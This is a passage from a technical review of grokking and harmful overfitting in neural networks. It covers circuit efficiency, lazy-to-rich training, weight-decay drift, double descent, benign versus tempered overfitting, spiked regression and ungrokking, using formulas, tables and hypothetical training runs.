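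The simulation shows that these conditions can produce a delay, but not that they cause it in real networks. Varma and colleagues also followed a randomly chosen transformer as it learned addition modulo 113. It had fitted its training data by step 200, when its weight norm was at its highest. The norm then fell while both circuits' estimated contributions to the correct answer rose until about step 1,500. Test loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The theory predicts this order, but the estimates are imperfect and probably count some of the memorising circuit's output as the generalising circuit's. The theory also doesn't explain why the generalising circuit develops slowly, which Varma and colleagues list as an open problem.

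### The critical dataset size

Circuit efficiency also explains why the amount of data matters so much. If an experimenter adds a new pair to the training set, a network that computes the rule already gives the right answer, so it doesn't need a larger weight norm. A network that stores answers has to store another one, and it needs a larger weight norm to stay equally confident about all of them. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while generalising remains as efficient as before.

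With only a handful of examples, storing them should be cheaper than implementing the rule. The two costs must then cross at some point, provided that the task has enough possible examples. The critical dataset size D* is the number of examples at which

weight norm needed to memorise D* examples = weight norm needed to implement the rule,

with equally large logits in both cases. Well above D*, weight decay leads to the rule. Well below it, weight decay leads to stored answers, however long training lasts. The strength of weight decay does not appear in this comparison, so changing it should alter the delay but not D*.

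Varma and colleagues tested the two halves of the argument separately. They trained networks on random labels to measure memorisation alone, and on large datasets to measure the rule alone. From the second group, they kept only networks in which more than 95% of the output had the regular form that the rule produces. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks did not. The results varied widely with the starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than any of the generalising ones.

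Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues reasoned that training might then settle on a mixture of the two, with test accuracy rising late but staying well below 100%, which they call semi-grokking. The theory allows this outcome but does not guarantee it, because training could also settle entirely on one circuit.

Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on addition modulo 113 to look for semi-grokking, using ten starting points for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. In one run with 1,532 pairs, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million and then climbed to 100%. The researchers suspect a more efficient version of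 the rule had formed by the final climb, because the weight norm dropped suddenly at the same time. They also expect many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training.

The experiment supports the prediction that something unusual happens near the critical size, but it does not show that the mixtures are stable. It also weakens the idea of a single critical size. One network trained from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 training pairs. In the ungrokking experiments, networks that had already learned the rule from the full table kept about the same accuracy when trained further on only 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits form. Run C's 500 pairs are therefore clearly too few, but no exact threshold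 separates run C from run A.

### Fixed features first, useful features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose an explanation of delayed generalisation that doesn't require weight decay or two competing circuits. A network computes intermediate quantities, called features, from its input. These features are random when training begins. The network can fit the data by combining the random features or by changing the features themselves.

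If the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

In lazy training, a network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. These features come from the gradient ∇f(w₀, x), which describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. Training that changes the features is called rich. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it fits its training data during the lazy stage, with features poorly suited to the task, and only later learns useful ones.

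Their main example is a task in which the correct output is half the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. If the input has D dimensions, a network that keeps its initial features needs a number of examples proportional to D² to learn this, while one that can change its features needs a number proportional to D. With a number of examples between these two, the initial features are enough to fit the training data but not to predict the outputs for new inputs. In the experiments, the test loss first rose, as the network fitted a linear function to a task that has no linear part, and then fell when the weights lined up with the hidden direction.

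The network trained without weight decay, and its weight norm grew. Kumar and colleagues observed the same in modular addition with p = 23, using a network with one hidden layer, plain gradient descent and squared error. Both cases contradict the claim that a network groks only when its weights shrink. But the modular addition example is a lenient test, because the network trained on 90% of the 529 pairs, leaving only about 53 to predict.

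Experimenters can also test this account directly by multiplying the network's output by a factor α. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so training stays lazy for longer. A small α forces the features to change early. Kumar and colleagues lengthened or removed the delay by varying α in several settings, including a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with cross-entropy loss and a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

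The MNIST result also clarifies earlier work that produced a delay by making the starting weights very large. Kumar and colleagues eliminated that delay by reducing α while keeping the starting weights large. Large starting weights therefore seem to delay generalisation because they make training lazy, not because of their size itself.

Circuit efficiency does not predict these results, because multiplying every output by the same factor α leaves the relative efficiency of the two circuits unchanged. But it doesn't rule them out, since α could change how fast each circuit forms. The two accounts may describe the same run in different terms, with the lazy solution as the memorising circuit. Varma's group assumes that the useful features arrive late, and Kumar and colleagues explain why, but Kumar's theory does not predict the dataset size or training time at which the change occurs.

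### Slow drift towards smaller weights

Many weight settings can fit the same training data. In a third family of explanations, training quickly reaches one of these settings and then moves slowly among them towards smaller weights. Boursier and colleagues (2025) analysed this drift mathematically, but according to *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026), the analysis did not prove that test performance is poor at the start of the drift and good at the end.

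Xu and colleagues prove the whole sequence for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model has more weights than training examples. Some directions in the space of weights therefore have no effect on any training prediction, though they do affect predictions on new inputs. The random starting values in these directions distort the test predictions, and fitting the training data does nothing to correct them. Only weight decay does, by multiplying them at each step by

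1 − ηλ,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and λ is the strength of weight decay. In the standard setting of their experiments, η is 1 and λ is 0.0001, so these values take about 23,000 steps to shrink to a tenth. The directions that affect the training predictions converge at a rate set mainly by the data, which can be much faster.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough training examples, enough weights and sufficiently weak weight decay, the model fits the training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time and eventually predicts well. In their simplest case, the correct answer is zero for every input, so the model has no pattern to discover. The delay is just the time weight decay needs to erase the random starting weights. A two-layer neural network trained on the same task responded similarly to changes in the training settings.

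In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) extends an exact analysis of linear models to neural networks near the end of training. The measured delay in modular addition followed the predicted dependence on weight decay. Consistent with this, five networks of equal width in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* generalised when their typical weight had fallen to between 0.016 and 0.025, despite having different designs and training settings. Two of them generalised at almost the same value, one after a delay of 26,000 steps and the other after 180,000. The study ran each configuration only once, and the weights were shrinking throughout, so this agreement does not prove that the size of the weights triggered generalisation.

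Quantities other than the weight norm can also drift. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaced ordinary weight decay with other penalties, including one on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Networks still learned modular addition after a delay, and weaker penalties made the delay longer. With the absolute-value penalty, the ordinary weight norm increased even though the network generalised. A drift theory therefore has to refer to whatever quantity the training method reduces.

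### Linear models that need no weight decay

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, found a delay in an even simpler case, where a linear model learns a linear function from more examples than it has weights. Let e be the difference between the model's weights and the correct ones, and let Σ be a matrix describing how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Then

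training loss = eᵀΣe and test loss = eᵀe.

An error in a direction where the training inputs hardly vary adds little to the training loss, so training corrects it slowly. New inputs vary equally in all directions on average, so the same error has its full effect on the test loss. Late in training, the test loss of a model with d weights and N training examples is approximately the training loss divided by (1 − √(d/N))². With 900 weights and 1,000 examples, the test loss is about 380 times the training loss.

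The training and test losses both fall smoothly. Accuracy appears to jump because it counts a prediction as correct only if its squared error is below a fixed threshold. Training errors fall below this threshold before test errors do, but the model does not change abruptly at either point. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of the accuracy measure and involves no transition from memorisation to understanding.

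Changing the threshold cannot remove every delay of this kind. Vedantam and colleagues studied a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and found a delay in its classification accuracy. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary determine where it moves. If one class has more of these examples, they can push the boundary away from its best position. The error in its position shrinks as the classifier's weights grow, but the weights grow only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) likewise describes a delay that requires no regularisation. It occurs when a flat boundary narrowly fails to separate the training data from the origin, the point where every input is zero. If a boundary can separate them, the model overfits and does not go on to generalise.

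In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) give each input one weak signal that always reveals the class and many random numbers unrelated to the class. The model quickly reaches high training accuracy by exploiting chance patterns in the random numbers. It learns to use the signal much more slowly, because the signal is weak and the model has to amplify it through a product of two weights. Varma's group also used a product of two weights to slow down their generalising table.

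If there are fewer random features than examples, the chance patterns cannot fully fit the training labels. The remaining error keeps strengthening the signal, and the model generalises late, even without weight decay. If there are more random features than examples, the chance patterns can fit every label, which leaves no error to strengthen the signal, and test accuracy ends at chance. These two outcomes resemble runs A and C.

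### What a delay proves

A learning curve in which test predictions improve only after the network has fitted the training data does not alone establish that the network has discovered a rule, since linear models with fixed features can show the same delay. The delay could reflect a new algorithm, better features, the disappearance of the random starting weights, or gradual progress that crosses a threshold.

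The test loss can rule out some of these possibilities. In Levi's model it falls from the start, but in Power and colleagues' division run it rose for about 100,000 steps before falling, so a smooth improvement hidden by a threshold cannot explain that run. Kumar's group also recommends looking at loss, because it guides training and because accuracy curves for regression tasks can be misleading.

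The strongest reason to say that networks learn a rule for modular addition is that researchers have looked inside them and found the regular waves that the rule uses. A linear model whose accuracy rises late only because it loses its random starting weights has no such structure. Researchers usually can't describe the solution that an image classifier or a language model has learned, so a delayed rise in accuracy alone should not count as evidence that the model has switched from memorising to understanding.

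### Whether weight decay is necessary

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that it relies on weight decay, since networks can grok without it. They suggest that gradient descent also pushes networks towards efficient solutions, but more weakly, which would explain why networks take longer to generalise as weight decay is reduced. Kumar's group, and Gning and Dohmatob, go further and treat weight decay as one of several influences.

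The solvable models suggest when weight decay is needed. If the training loss still differs between good and bad weights after the model has reached high training accuracy, as in Levi's case with more examples than weights, further training can correct the weights without it. If changing the weights in some directions has no effect on the training loss, as in the case that Xu and colleagues studied, only weight decay or something like it can correct errors in those directions. Similarly, in Levi's equations, part of the test loss never disappears when there are more weights than examples and no weight decay.

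Experiments on addition modulo 97 in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) show how much the strength of weight decay matters. The second paper tested eight values with ten runs each.

| Experiment | Weak weight decay | Middle range | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, feed-forward network | 0 of 3 runs generalised at 0.00001 | 3 of 3 from 0.0001 to 0.001, with the mean delay falling from 220,000 to about 25,000 steps | 0 of 3 at 0.002, where the network could not fit its training data |
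| *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, transformer | 0 of 3 at 0.01 | 3 of 3 from 0.1 to 5, with mean delays of about 203,000 and 24,000 steps at the two ends | No failure up to 5, the highest value tested |
| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | 0 of 10 at 0.001 and 0.01 | 10 of 10 from 0.1 to 1, with the mean generalisation time falling from 12,700 to 2,100 steps | 3 of 10 at 2, and 0 of 10 at 5 |

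The values cannot be compared between rows, because the training methods apply weight decay differently. The failures at the weak end of the weight decay range do not prove that weight decay is necessary. The first study stopped after 400,000 steps, while Power and colleagues' division run without weight decay needed nearly a million to generalise. Limited numerical precision may also have caused some failures. Xu and colleagues cite Prieto and colleagues (2025), who trace the absence of grokking without regularisation to rounding errors in calculating the probabilities.

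The failures at the strong end have more than one cause. A network may be unable to fit its training data at all, as in the first row of the table. Gning and Dohmatob describe how weight decay can also suppress the useful signal. With 400 examples, 360 random features and a signal of strength 0.01, weight decay of 0.001 prevented their model from reaching 95% test accuracy. With a signal ten times as strong, the model reached 95% at every weight decay setting shown.

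This result fits Varma's account better than it first appears. To make full use of such a weak signal, the model needs squared weights totalling about 200, while the best fit the random features can provide needs only about 9. Weight decay therefore works against the generalising solution here. It helps when the rule can be implemented with relatively small weights, so its effect in modular addition may not carry over to other tasks.

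### Is grokking an artefact of contrived experiments?

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the phenomenon needs no special explanation because it rarely occurs in practice. Besides the reliance on small algorithmic datasets and inflated starting weights, they point out that the delay usually becomes less extreme as the dataset grows, and that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Some algorithmic experiments are artificial in another way, such as those in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), which lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant dimensions to the inputs. The same paper reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for predicting unknown values from known ones.

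Xu and colleagues offer a partial reply. They cite reports of grokking in image classification and large language models, though these reports do not show how often practitioners should expect it. Their proof requires only a standard method with many weights, random starting values and weak weight decay, none of which is unusual. But they also conclude that grokking results from specific training conditions and that suitable settings can eliminate it, which is close to what Jeffares and van der Schaar say.

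Jeffares and van der Schaar value grokking as an extreme case for testing general theories of learning, and they credit it with encouraging better measures of progress during training. But they object to explanations that apply only to grokking. This objection largely does not apply to the lazy-to-rich account and the work on linear models, because they concern how fast any model learns different parts of a task.

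Varma and colleagues suggest why a general mechanism might seldom produce a visible plateau. Modular addition has two groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient, the other learned slowly but efficient, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits, for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the researchers expect these to differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. Individual abilities could then improve late and at different times while the overall test score rises smoothly.

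## Harmful overfitting: when fitting the data makes predictions worse

A network on a plateau predicts badly, but it may never have predicted any better, so calling its overfitting harmful requires a baseline that its predictions are worse than. Researchers use two kinds of baseline. The first is an earlier checkpoint of the network, or a model that fits the same training data less closely. The second is the Bayes error, the lowest error that any model could reach, which is above zero if the answers contain unpredictable noise.

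Comparing final test error with its earlier minimum can give a different result from comparing it with the lowest reachable error. *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition* (2026) reports both comparisons for small networks fitted to repeated weighings of seeds absorbing water. Test error was lowest after 500 training iterations and 3% higher, on average, after 20,000. By then it was 8% above the lowest reachable error, which the study takes to be the scatter of a single weighing. Stopping at the best checkpoint would therefore have left more than half of the 8% gap. The 3% rise was small compared with its variation between data splits, so test error probably fell in some of them.

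### Both comparisons applied to the four runs

At step 50,000, all four hypothetical runs have 100% training accuracy and about 1% test accuracy.

| Run | Best earlier test accuracy | Loss since then | Best possible test accuracy | Gap to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plateau before delayed generalisation | About 1% | None | 100% | 99 points |
| B: random labels | About 1% | None | About 1% | None |
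| C: too little data | About 1% | None | 100% | 99 points |
| D: rule learned, then lost | Nearly 100% | About 99 points | 100% | 99 points |

Only run D shows harm compared with an earlier checkpoint. A test accuracy of 1% is not enough to establish this kind of harm without a higher score from the same network or from a less closely fitted one. The gap to the best possible accuracy is equally large in runs A, C and D, and would be the same in an untrained network, so it does not show whether fitting caused the problem.

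Small declines on a plateau can also be due to chance. A network that is guessing gets about 68 test pairs right, and this number typically varies by about eight. If an experimenter picks the best of many checkpoints, its accuracy might be 1.3%, and a later checkpoint at 1.0% would look slightly worse by chance alone.

Whether overfitting is harmful also depends on the measure. Suppose the network in run B gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.999 on every test pair and spreads the rest evenly over the other answers. Its test loss is then about 11.4, against 4.57 for a uniform guess, although accuracy is about 1% in both cases. Measured by loss, the fitted network is much worse than it was at the start of training, and the same can be true of runs A and C. This harms someone who relies on the probabilities, for example to decide which answers to check by hand, but makes no difference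 to someone who uses only the top answer.

Comparisons with another model need similar care. A copy of run A with stronger weight decay might already have learned the rule by step 50,000. Run A would look worse at that step because it generalises later, even though both networks fit their training data perfectly.

### The classical explanation: fitting noise

Suppose each training answer is a measurement, equal to the true value plus a random error with variance σ². A model that predicts the true value has an expected squared error of σ² on a new measurement, and no model can do better. A model that has fitted one noisy measurement exactly will repeat that measurement's error when it sees the same input again. The new measurement has an independent error of its own, so the expected squared error is

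σ² + σ² = 2σ².

Fitting the noise has doubled the error at that input.

In the classical picture, training captures the real pattern first and the noise later. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes overfitting as the result of training past the signal and into the noise. Test error then follows a U-shaped curve over training time. Textbooks show the same curve as model size increases. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) summarises the classical advice that a model should be rich enough to express the structure in the data but simple enough to avoid fitting spurious patterns.

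Language models trained repeatedly on the same text often show this curve. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), small models trained on 10 million to 100 million unique tokens of web text reached their lowest validation loss after about 9 to 14 passes through the data. Validation loss then rose while training loss kept falling. Averaging the outputs of several models reduced this rise and moved the best stopping point later, which would be expected if part of the damage comes from noise that differs between models.

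Model size affects when held-out loss begins to rise. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares models trained for different numbers of passes over the data. Among models with 511 million parameters trained on a billion different tokens, held-out loss was lowest at about six passes. Models with 14, 31 and 59 million parameters showed no clear rise even after 64 passes, although a formula fitted to the other results had predicted small rises for all three.

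A test set that overlaps with the training set can hide harmful overfitting. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026) re-examines networks trained on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Without early stopping, test loss gradually rose as training loss fell. The rise was clearest for languages whose test sets contained more strings absent from the training set.

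All the training answers in run D are correct, so label noise cannot explain the harm. The harm must come from how the network produces those answers.

### When the rise in test error is temporary

Test error sometimes falls again after the rise in the classical curve. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels wrong. During training, test error in the smallest networks fell. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the training set, it fell and then rose, as in the classical curve. In large networks it fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again, an example of double descent over training time.

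A similar curve appears across fully trained models of increasing size, peaking where the model is just large enough to fit the data. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a model of this size has effectively only one way to fit every example, so wrong labels distort the whole solution. A larger model can fit the examples in many ways, and training tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with less harm to its other predictions. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019) illustrates this with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every training point and still follows the true curve quite closely.

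Nakkiran and colleagues extend this idea to training time. They define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises this number. They propose that test error peaks when this number is about equal to the size of the training set.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) offers a different explanation. If a network learns some parts of a task quickly and others slowly, each part can have its own U-shaped error curve. The sum of two such curves with minima at different times can fall, rise and fall again.

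Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, found evidence for this second explanation. They propose that wrong labels mainly disturb the features a network learns first, while useful features it learns slowly bring the error down again later. When they removed fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 strongest components, the second descent disappeared and test accuracy fell. In another experiment, they replaced the final layer of networks at various stages of training with an approximation of its fully trained version. This removed the temporary rise in test error without making the error worse. Since the result depends on how the final layer is trained, they regard it as a counterexample to the theory of effective model complexity.

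Stephenson and Lee also measured when the earlier checkpoint remains better. For a network of standard width, this depended on the share of wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Test error over training | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Falls, with no temporary rise | No clear reason to stop early |
| 2.5% to 5% | Falls, rises and falls again | End of training |
| 10% | Falls, rises and falls again | Earlier checkpoint |

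These percentages are not general thresholds. Nakkiran and colleagues report a case with 10% wrong labels where the final error was lower than the first minimum, though they used a different training method.

Whether overfitting is harmful can therefore depend on when in training the network is evaluated. At the peak, the network performs worse than its earlier checkpoint. By the end of training, it may perform better than that checkpoint, or it may have recovered only part of the lost performance.

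Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, show that test loss does not always fall again after a network has fitted wrong labels. They trained three networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. In the deepest network, test loss rose until about the 7,000th pass through the data and then fell. In the middle one it levelled off, and in the shallowest it rose without falling again. By the end of training, all three fitted the correct and the wrong labels about equally well.

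Kubo and colleagues describe double descent as delayed generalisation after overfitting, and further training helps their network as it does in run A. But their network learned the correctly labelled images first, so it already classified many test images correctly before test loss began to rise, whereas run A has no good early checkpoint. An experimenter with a full record of test accuracy can therefore tell the two apart.

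*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) notes that researchers described double descent about three decades before it became a well-known puzzle of deep learning. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt its practical importance. They note that double descent with model size is no longer expected with early stopping, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

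### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Comparing a model's test error with the best possible error allows a finer classification of overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, asked when a model can fit every noisy label exactly and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. They called this benign overfitting. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, added "tempered" as a middle category between benign and catastrophic, and defined all three by what happens to the expected test error as the number of training examples grows without limit.

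| Type | Limit of squared error in regression | Limit of error rate with K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible error | The best possible error |
| Tempered | Above the best possible, but finite | Above the best possible, but below that of guessing |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | 1 − 1/K, the same as guessing |

A method that copies the answer of the nearest training example shows tempered overfitting. With enough data, the nearest example is almost identical to the new input, so the method repeats that example's noise, and its squared error approaches 2σ² instead of σ².

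Whether overfitting is benign depends on which input directions the model can use to fit the noise. Bartlett and colleagues studied linear regression with more weights than examples, using the smallest-norm weights that fit the data exactly. If the inputs vary a lot in some directions and only a little in very many others, the model can fit the noise by making small adjustments in all the low-variation directions. A new input has a different random mixture of these directions, so the adjustments mostly cancel out and hardly affect the prediction.

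Up to constant factors, and if there are enough weak directions, the noise adds

σ² × (k/n + n/R)

to the expected error. Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of strong directions, and R is the effective number of weak ones, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the sum in brackets is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The weak directions must also have a small enough total variance, or they will distort the model's estimate of the real pattern.

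Mallinar and colleagues obtained all three types from kernel regression, which predicts an answer from a new input's similarity to the training examples. The choice of similarity measure determines how readily the method learns each of an endless series of patterns, and each pattern's eigenvalue measures how readily it is learned. If the i-th eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/i^a, with a above 1, and the method fits the data exactly, test error approaches a × σ², which is tempered overfitting. The overfitting is benign if the eigenvalues shrink much more slowly and catastrophic if they shrink much faster.

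For one common similarity measure, the Laplace kernel, a = 1 + 1/d for inputs with d dimensions. The limiting error is therefore 10% above the best possible when d = 10 and 1% above it when d = 100. The Gaussian kernel, which is smoother, overfits catastrophically. In this analysis, adding a fixed penalty on large weights makes either kernel benign, though the model no longer fits every training answer exactly. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but experiments with artificial data agreed with it.

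In the group's experiments, neural networks mostly showed tempered overfitting. When the researchers trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 until they fitted all the training labels, more wrong labels led to higher test error. Larger training sets did not remove the effect. On a task with two digits from photographs of house numbers, networks came close to benign behaviour when training stopped at the best time, but not when it continued until they fitted every label.

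In another of their experiments, the correct output was 1 for every input, but the training answers contained random noise with a variance of 1. The networks came close to the best possible test error early on. Once training error fell below that level, the networks could reduce it further only by fitting noise, and test error rose for the rest of training. It settled at a finite level above the best possible. Under the limit definition, this overfitting was tempered, but it was still harmful compared with the earlier checkpoint.

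These labels describe how a training method behaves as its dataset grows, so they do not apply to a single checkpoint. At step 50,000, all four hypothetical runs do no better than guessing, which looks catastrophic, but run A would reach nearly 100% test accuracy if the same method trained for longer on the same data. The addition table also has only 9,409 entries, so the training set cannot keep growing without using up the pairs needed for testing.

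Researchers sometimes use the word "benign" more loosely. Kubo and colleagues apply it to their deepest network because it improved again after fitting the wrong labels, but that improvement does not show that its error was close to the lowest possible.

Truly benign overfitting also depends on conditions that real data may not meet. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that overfitting in linear regression is generally not benign if the correct answers do not follow a linear rule. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) finds that a simplified transformer overfits harmfully when the number of examples, multiplied by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, stays bounded as the problem grows. Halving the signal-to-noise ratio quadruples the number of examples needed to keep that product the same.

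### When one direction in the data is stronger

The number of strong and weak directions matters, but so does whether the answer depends on the strong ones. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) analyses data in which a single direction, called a spike, has more variance than all the others. *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) proves a version of the result for inputs with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

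Each input x has d features, and there are n training examples. As in the analysis by Bartlett and colleagues, the model is a linear regression that fits the data exactly with the smallest possible weight norm. As d and n grow with a fixed ratio, its expected squared test error exceeds the best possible by

excess error = s²/(c − 1) + α²τ²(1 − 1/c) × [b² + ρ² × F]

F = c²(1 + γ)/(c + γ)².

| Symbol | Meaning |
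|---|---|
| c | Features per training example, d/n, which must be above 1 |
| τ² | Variance of the inputs in every ordinary direction |
| γ | Strength of the spike, whose direction has variance τ²(1 + γ) |
| α | A constant that scales the true answers, which are α times the weighted sum of the features, plus noise |
| s² | Variance of the noise in the answers |
| ρ | The part of the true weight vector that lies along the spike |
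| b² | The squared length of the rest of the true weight vector |

The spike affects the result only through F. With four features per example (c = 4), F is 1 without a spike, 1.25 at γ = 4, 1 again at γ = 8 and about 0.58 at γ = 20. A moderate spike therefore increases the error and a strong one reduces it.

Two opposing effects produce this pattern. A spike makes its own direction easier to learn, but it also makes new inputs vary more in that direction, so any weight the model misses there adds more to the prediction error. With c = 4 and no spike, the fitted model misses 75% of the true weight along any given direction. At γ = 4 it misses 37.5% along the spike, half as much, which reduces the squared effect to a quarter. New inputs have five times the variance in that direction, so the error from it is 5/4, or 1.25, times its no-spike value. At γ = 20 the model misses 12.5%, one sixth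 of the no-spike share. The squared effect falls to 1/36 and the variance is 21 times as large, so the error is 21/36, or about 0.58, times its no-spike value.

In general, F is above 1 when γ is below c(c − 2), which is 8 for c = 4. The spike is detectable when γ is above √c, which is 2 here, because with enough data the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix then lies above the range that ordinary variation produces. Detectable spikes therefore increase the error when γ is between 2 and 8 and reduce it when γ is above 8, so detecting a spike is not enough to tell which effect it has.

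Li and Sonthalia use a stricter condition for detection, γ > (1 + √c)², which is 9 for c = 4. Under that condition, every detectable spike would help here, and harmful spikes would be detectable only with more than about 4.2 features per example. Their condition requires the spike alone to exceed the noise range. In the data, the spike adds to the ordinary variation, so a smaller spike is enough to push the combined eigenvalue out of that range.

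### Alignment with the answer

The factor F applies only to ρ², the part of the true weights that lies along the spike. If the answer does not depend on the spike's direction, ρ is zero and the spike has no effect on the error, however strong it is. The table gives the excess error for c = 4, α = τ² = 1, a true weight vector of length 1 and noise variance 0.3.

| Spike strength γ | F | No alignment (ρ² = 0) | Half alignment (ρ² = 0.5) | Full alignment (ρ² = 1) |
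|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

In this model it helps only if the spike is strong enough, even when the answer depends on the most prominent direction in the data.

The three types of overfitting reappear when the number of features per example grows without limit. Suppose the answer depends only on the spike. If γ stays fixed, overfitting is tempered. If γ = c, then F = (1 + c)/4, which grows without limit, so overfitting is catastrophic. If γ grows faster than c², F approaches zero and overfitting is benign. Strengthening the spike can therefore turn tempered overfitting into catastrophic overfitting before making it benign. Mallinar and colleagues instead let the number of examples grow for a fixed task.

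"Catastrophic" refers to the absolute error, and Prakash and Martin note that the variance of the answers may also increase. With full alignment and no noise in the answers, raising γ from 0 to 4 increases the squared error from 0.75 to 0.94. But the variance of the answers rises from 1 to 5, so the error falls from 75% of that variance to 19%. By this relative measure, a stronger spike always helps when the answer depends only on the spike.

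The formula also differs from the test for harm in run D, which compares a model with its own earlier checkpoint. The formula compares data that has a spike with data that has none, and the model fits its training examples exactly in both cases. A value of F above 1 therefore does not mean that fitting the data more closely made the predictions worse.

The theorem also does not cover trained neural networks. It concerns a linear model on Gaussian inputs, where the true rule is linear and the data has a single spike. When Li and Sonthalia let the answer depend on the spike and on the remaining variation with different strengths, benign overfitting became impossible unless the test data followed a different rule from the training data. They also trained small three-layer networks. Alignment with the spike raised the error when the answer depended weakly on the spike, lowered it at a middle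 strength and raised it again at a high one. This pattern matched the linear theory, but the networks were trained on artificial data generated from the model that the theory assumes.

Prakash and Martin use the theorem to interpret spikes in the weight matrices of trained networks, which differ from spikes in the data. They treat the theorem as a simplified model of how a spike could do harm. To test the effect of each spike in a real network, they remove it and measure the change in test error.

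## Networks that learn the rule and then lose it

Run D loses a rule it had already learned. Researchers have made networks do this in three ways, called ungrokking, forgetting and anti-grokking. In all three, the network ends up predicting new data worse than an earlier checkpoint did, but the causes differ. An experimenter can tell them apart by checking whether the training data changed, whether training accuracy also fell, and how the outcome depends on weight decay.

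| | Training data | Training accuracy | Effect of stronger weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrokking | Cut to a small subset | Stays at 100% | None on the final test accuracy |
| Forgetting | Unchanged | Falls to chance | Causes the loss |
| Anti-grokking | Unchanged | Stays near 100% | Made the loss smaller in the one experiment that varied it |

### Ungrokking: too few examples to keep the rule

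Varma and colleagues used their theory of circuit efficiency to predict ungrokking before they looked for it. If a network that has learned the rule is trained further on fewer examples than the critical dataset size, weight decay should replace the rule with stored answers, even though the rule still fits every remaining example.

Small transformers were trained on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then trained further on only a subset. Seven subset sizes were tested, from 390 to 1,494 pairs (about 3% to 12% of the table), with ten runs each. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy remained high with the largest subsets, settled at intermediate levels with medium-sized ones and fell close to zero with the smallest.

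Every test pair in the second stage had been a training pair in the first, so the networks' 100% accuracy at the start does not prove that they had learned the rule. The evidence for that comes from inside the networks. Varma's group describe the starting networks as containing only the generalising circuit, by which they mean that almost all of the output has the regular wave form the rule produces.

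Ungrokking is a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability during further training. Catastrophic forgetting usually involves new examples, but here the researchers only removed old ones.

The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay should not affect the final test accuracy. Training minimises

total loss = cross-entropy + (λ/2) × (weight norm)²,

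where λ is the strength of weight decay. Suppose the rule and the stored answers achieve the same cross-entropy with weight norms R and M. The difference between their total losses is then

(λ/2) × (R² − M²).

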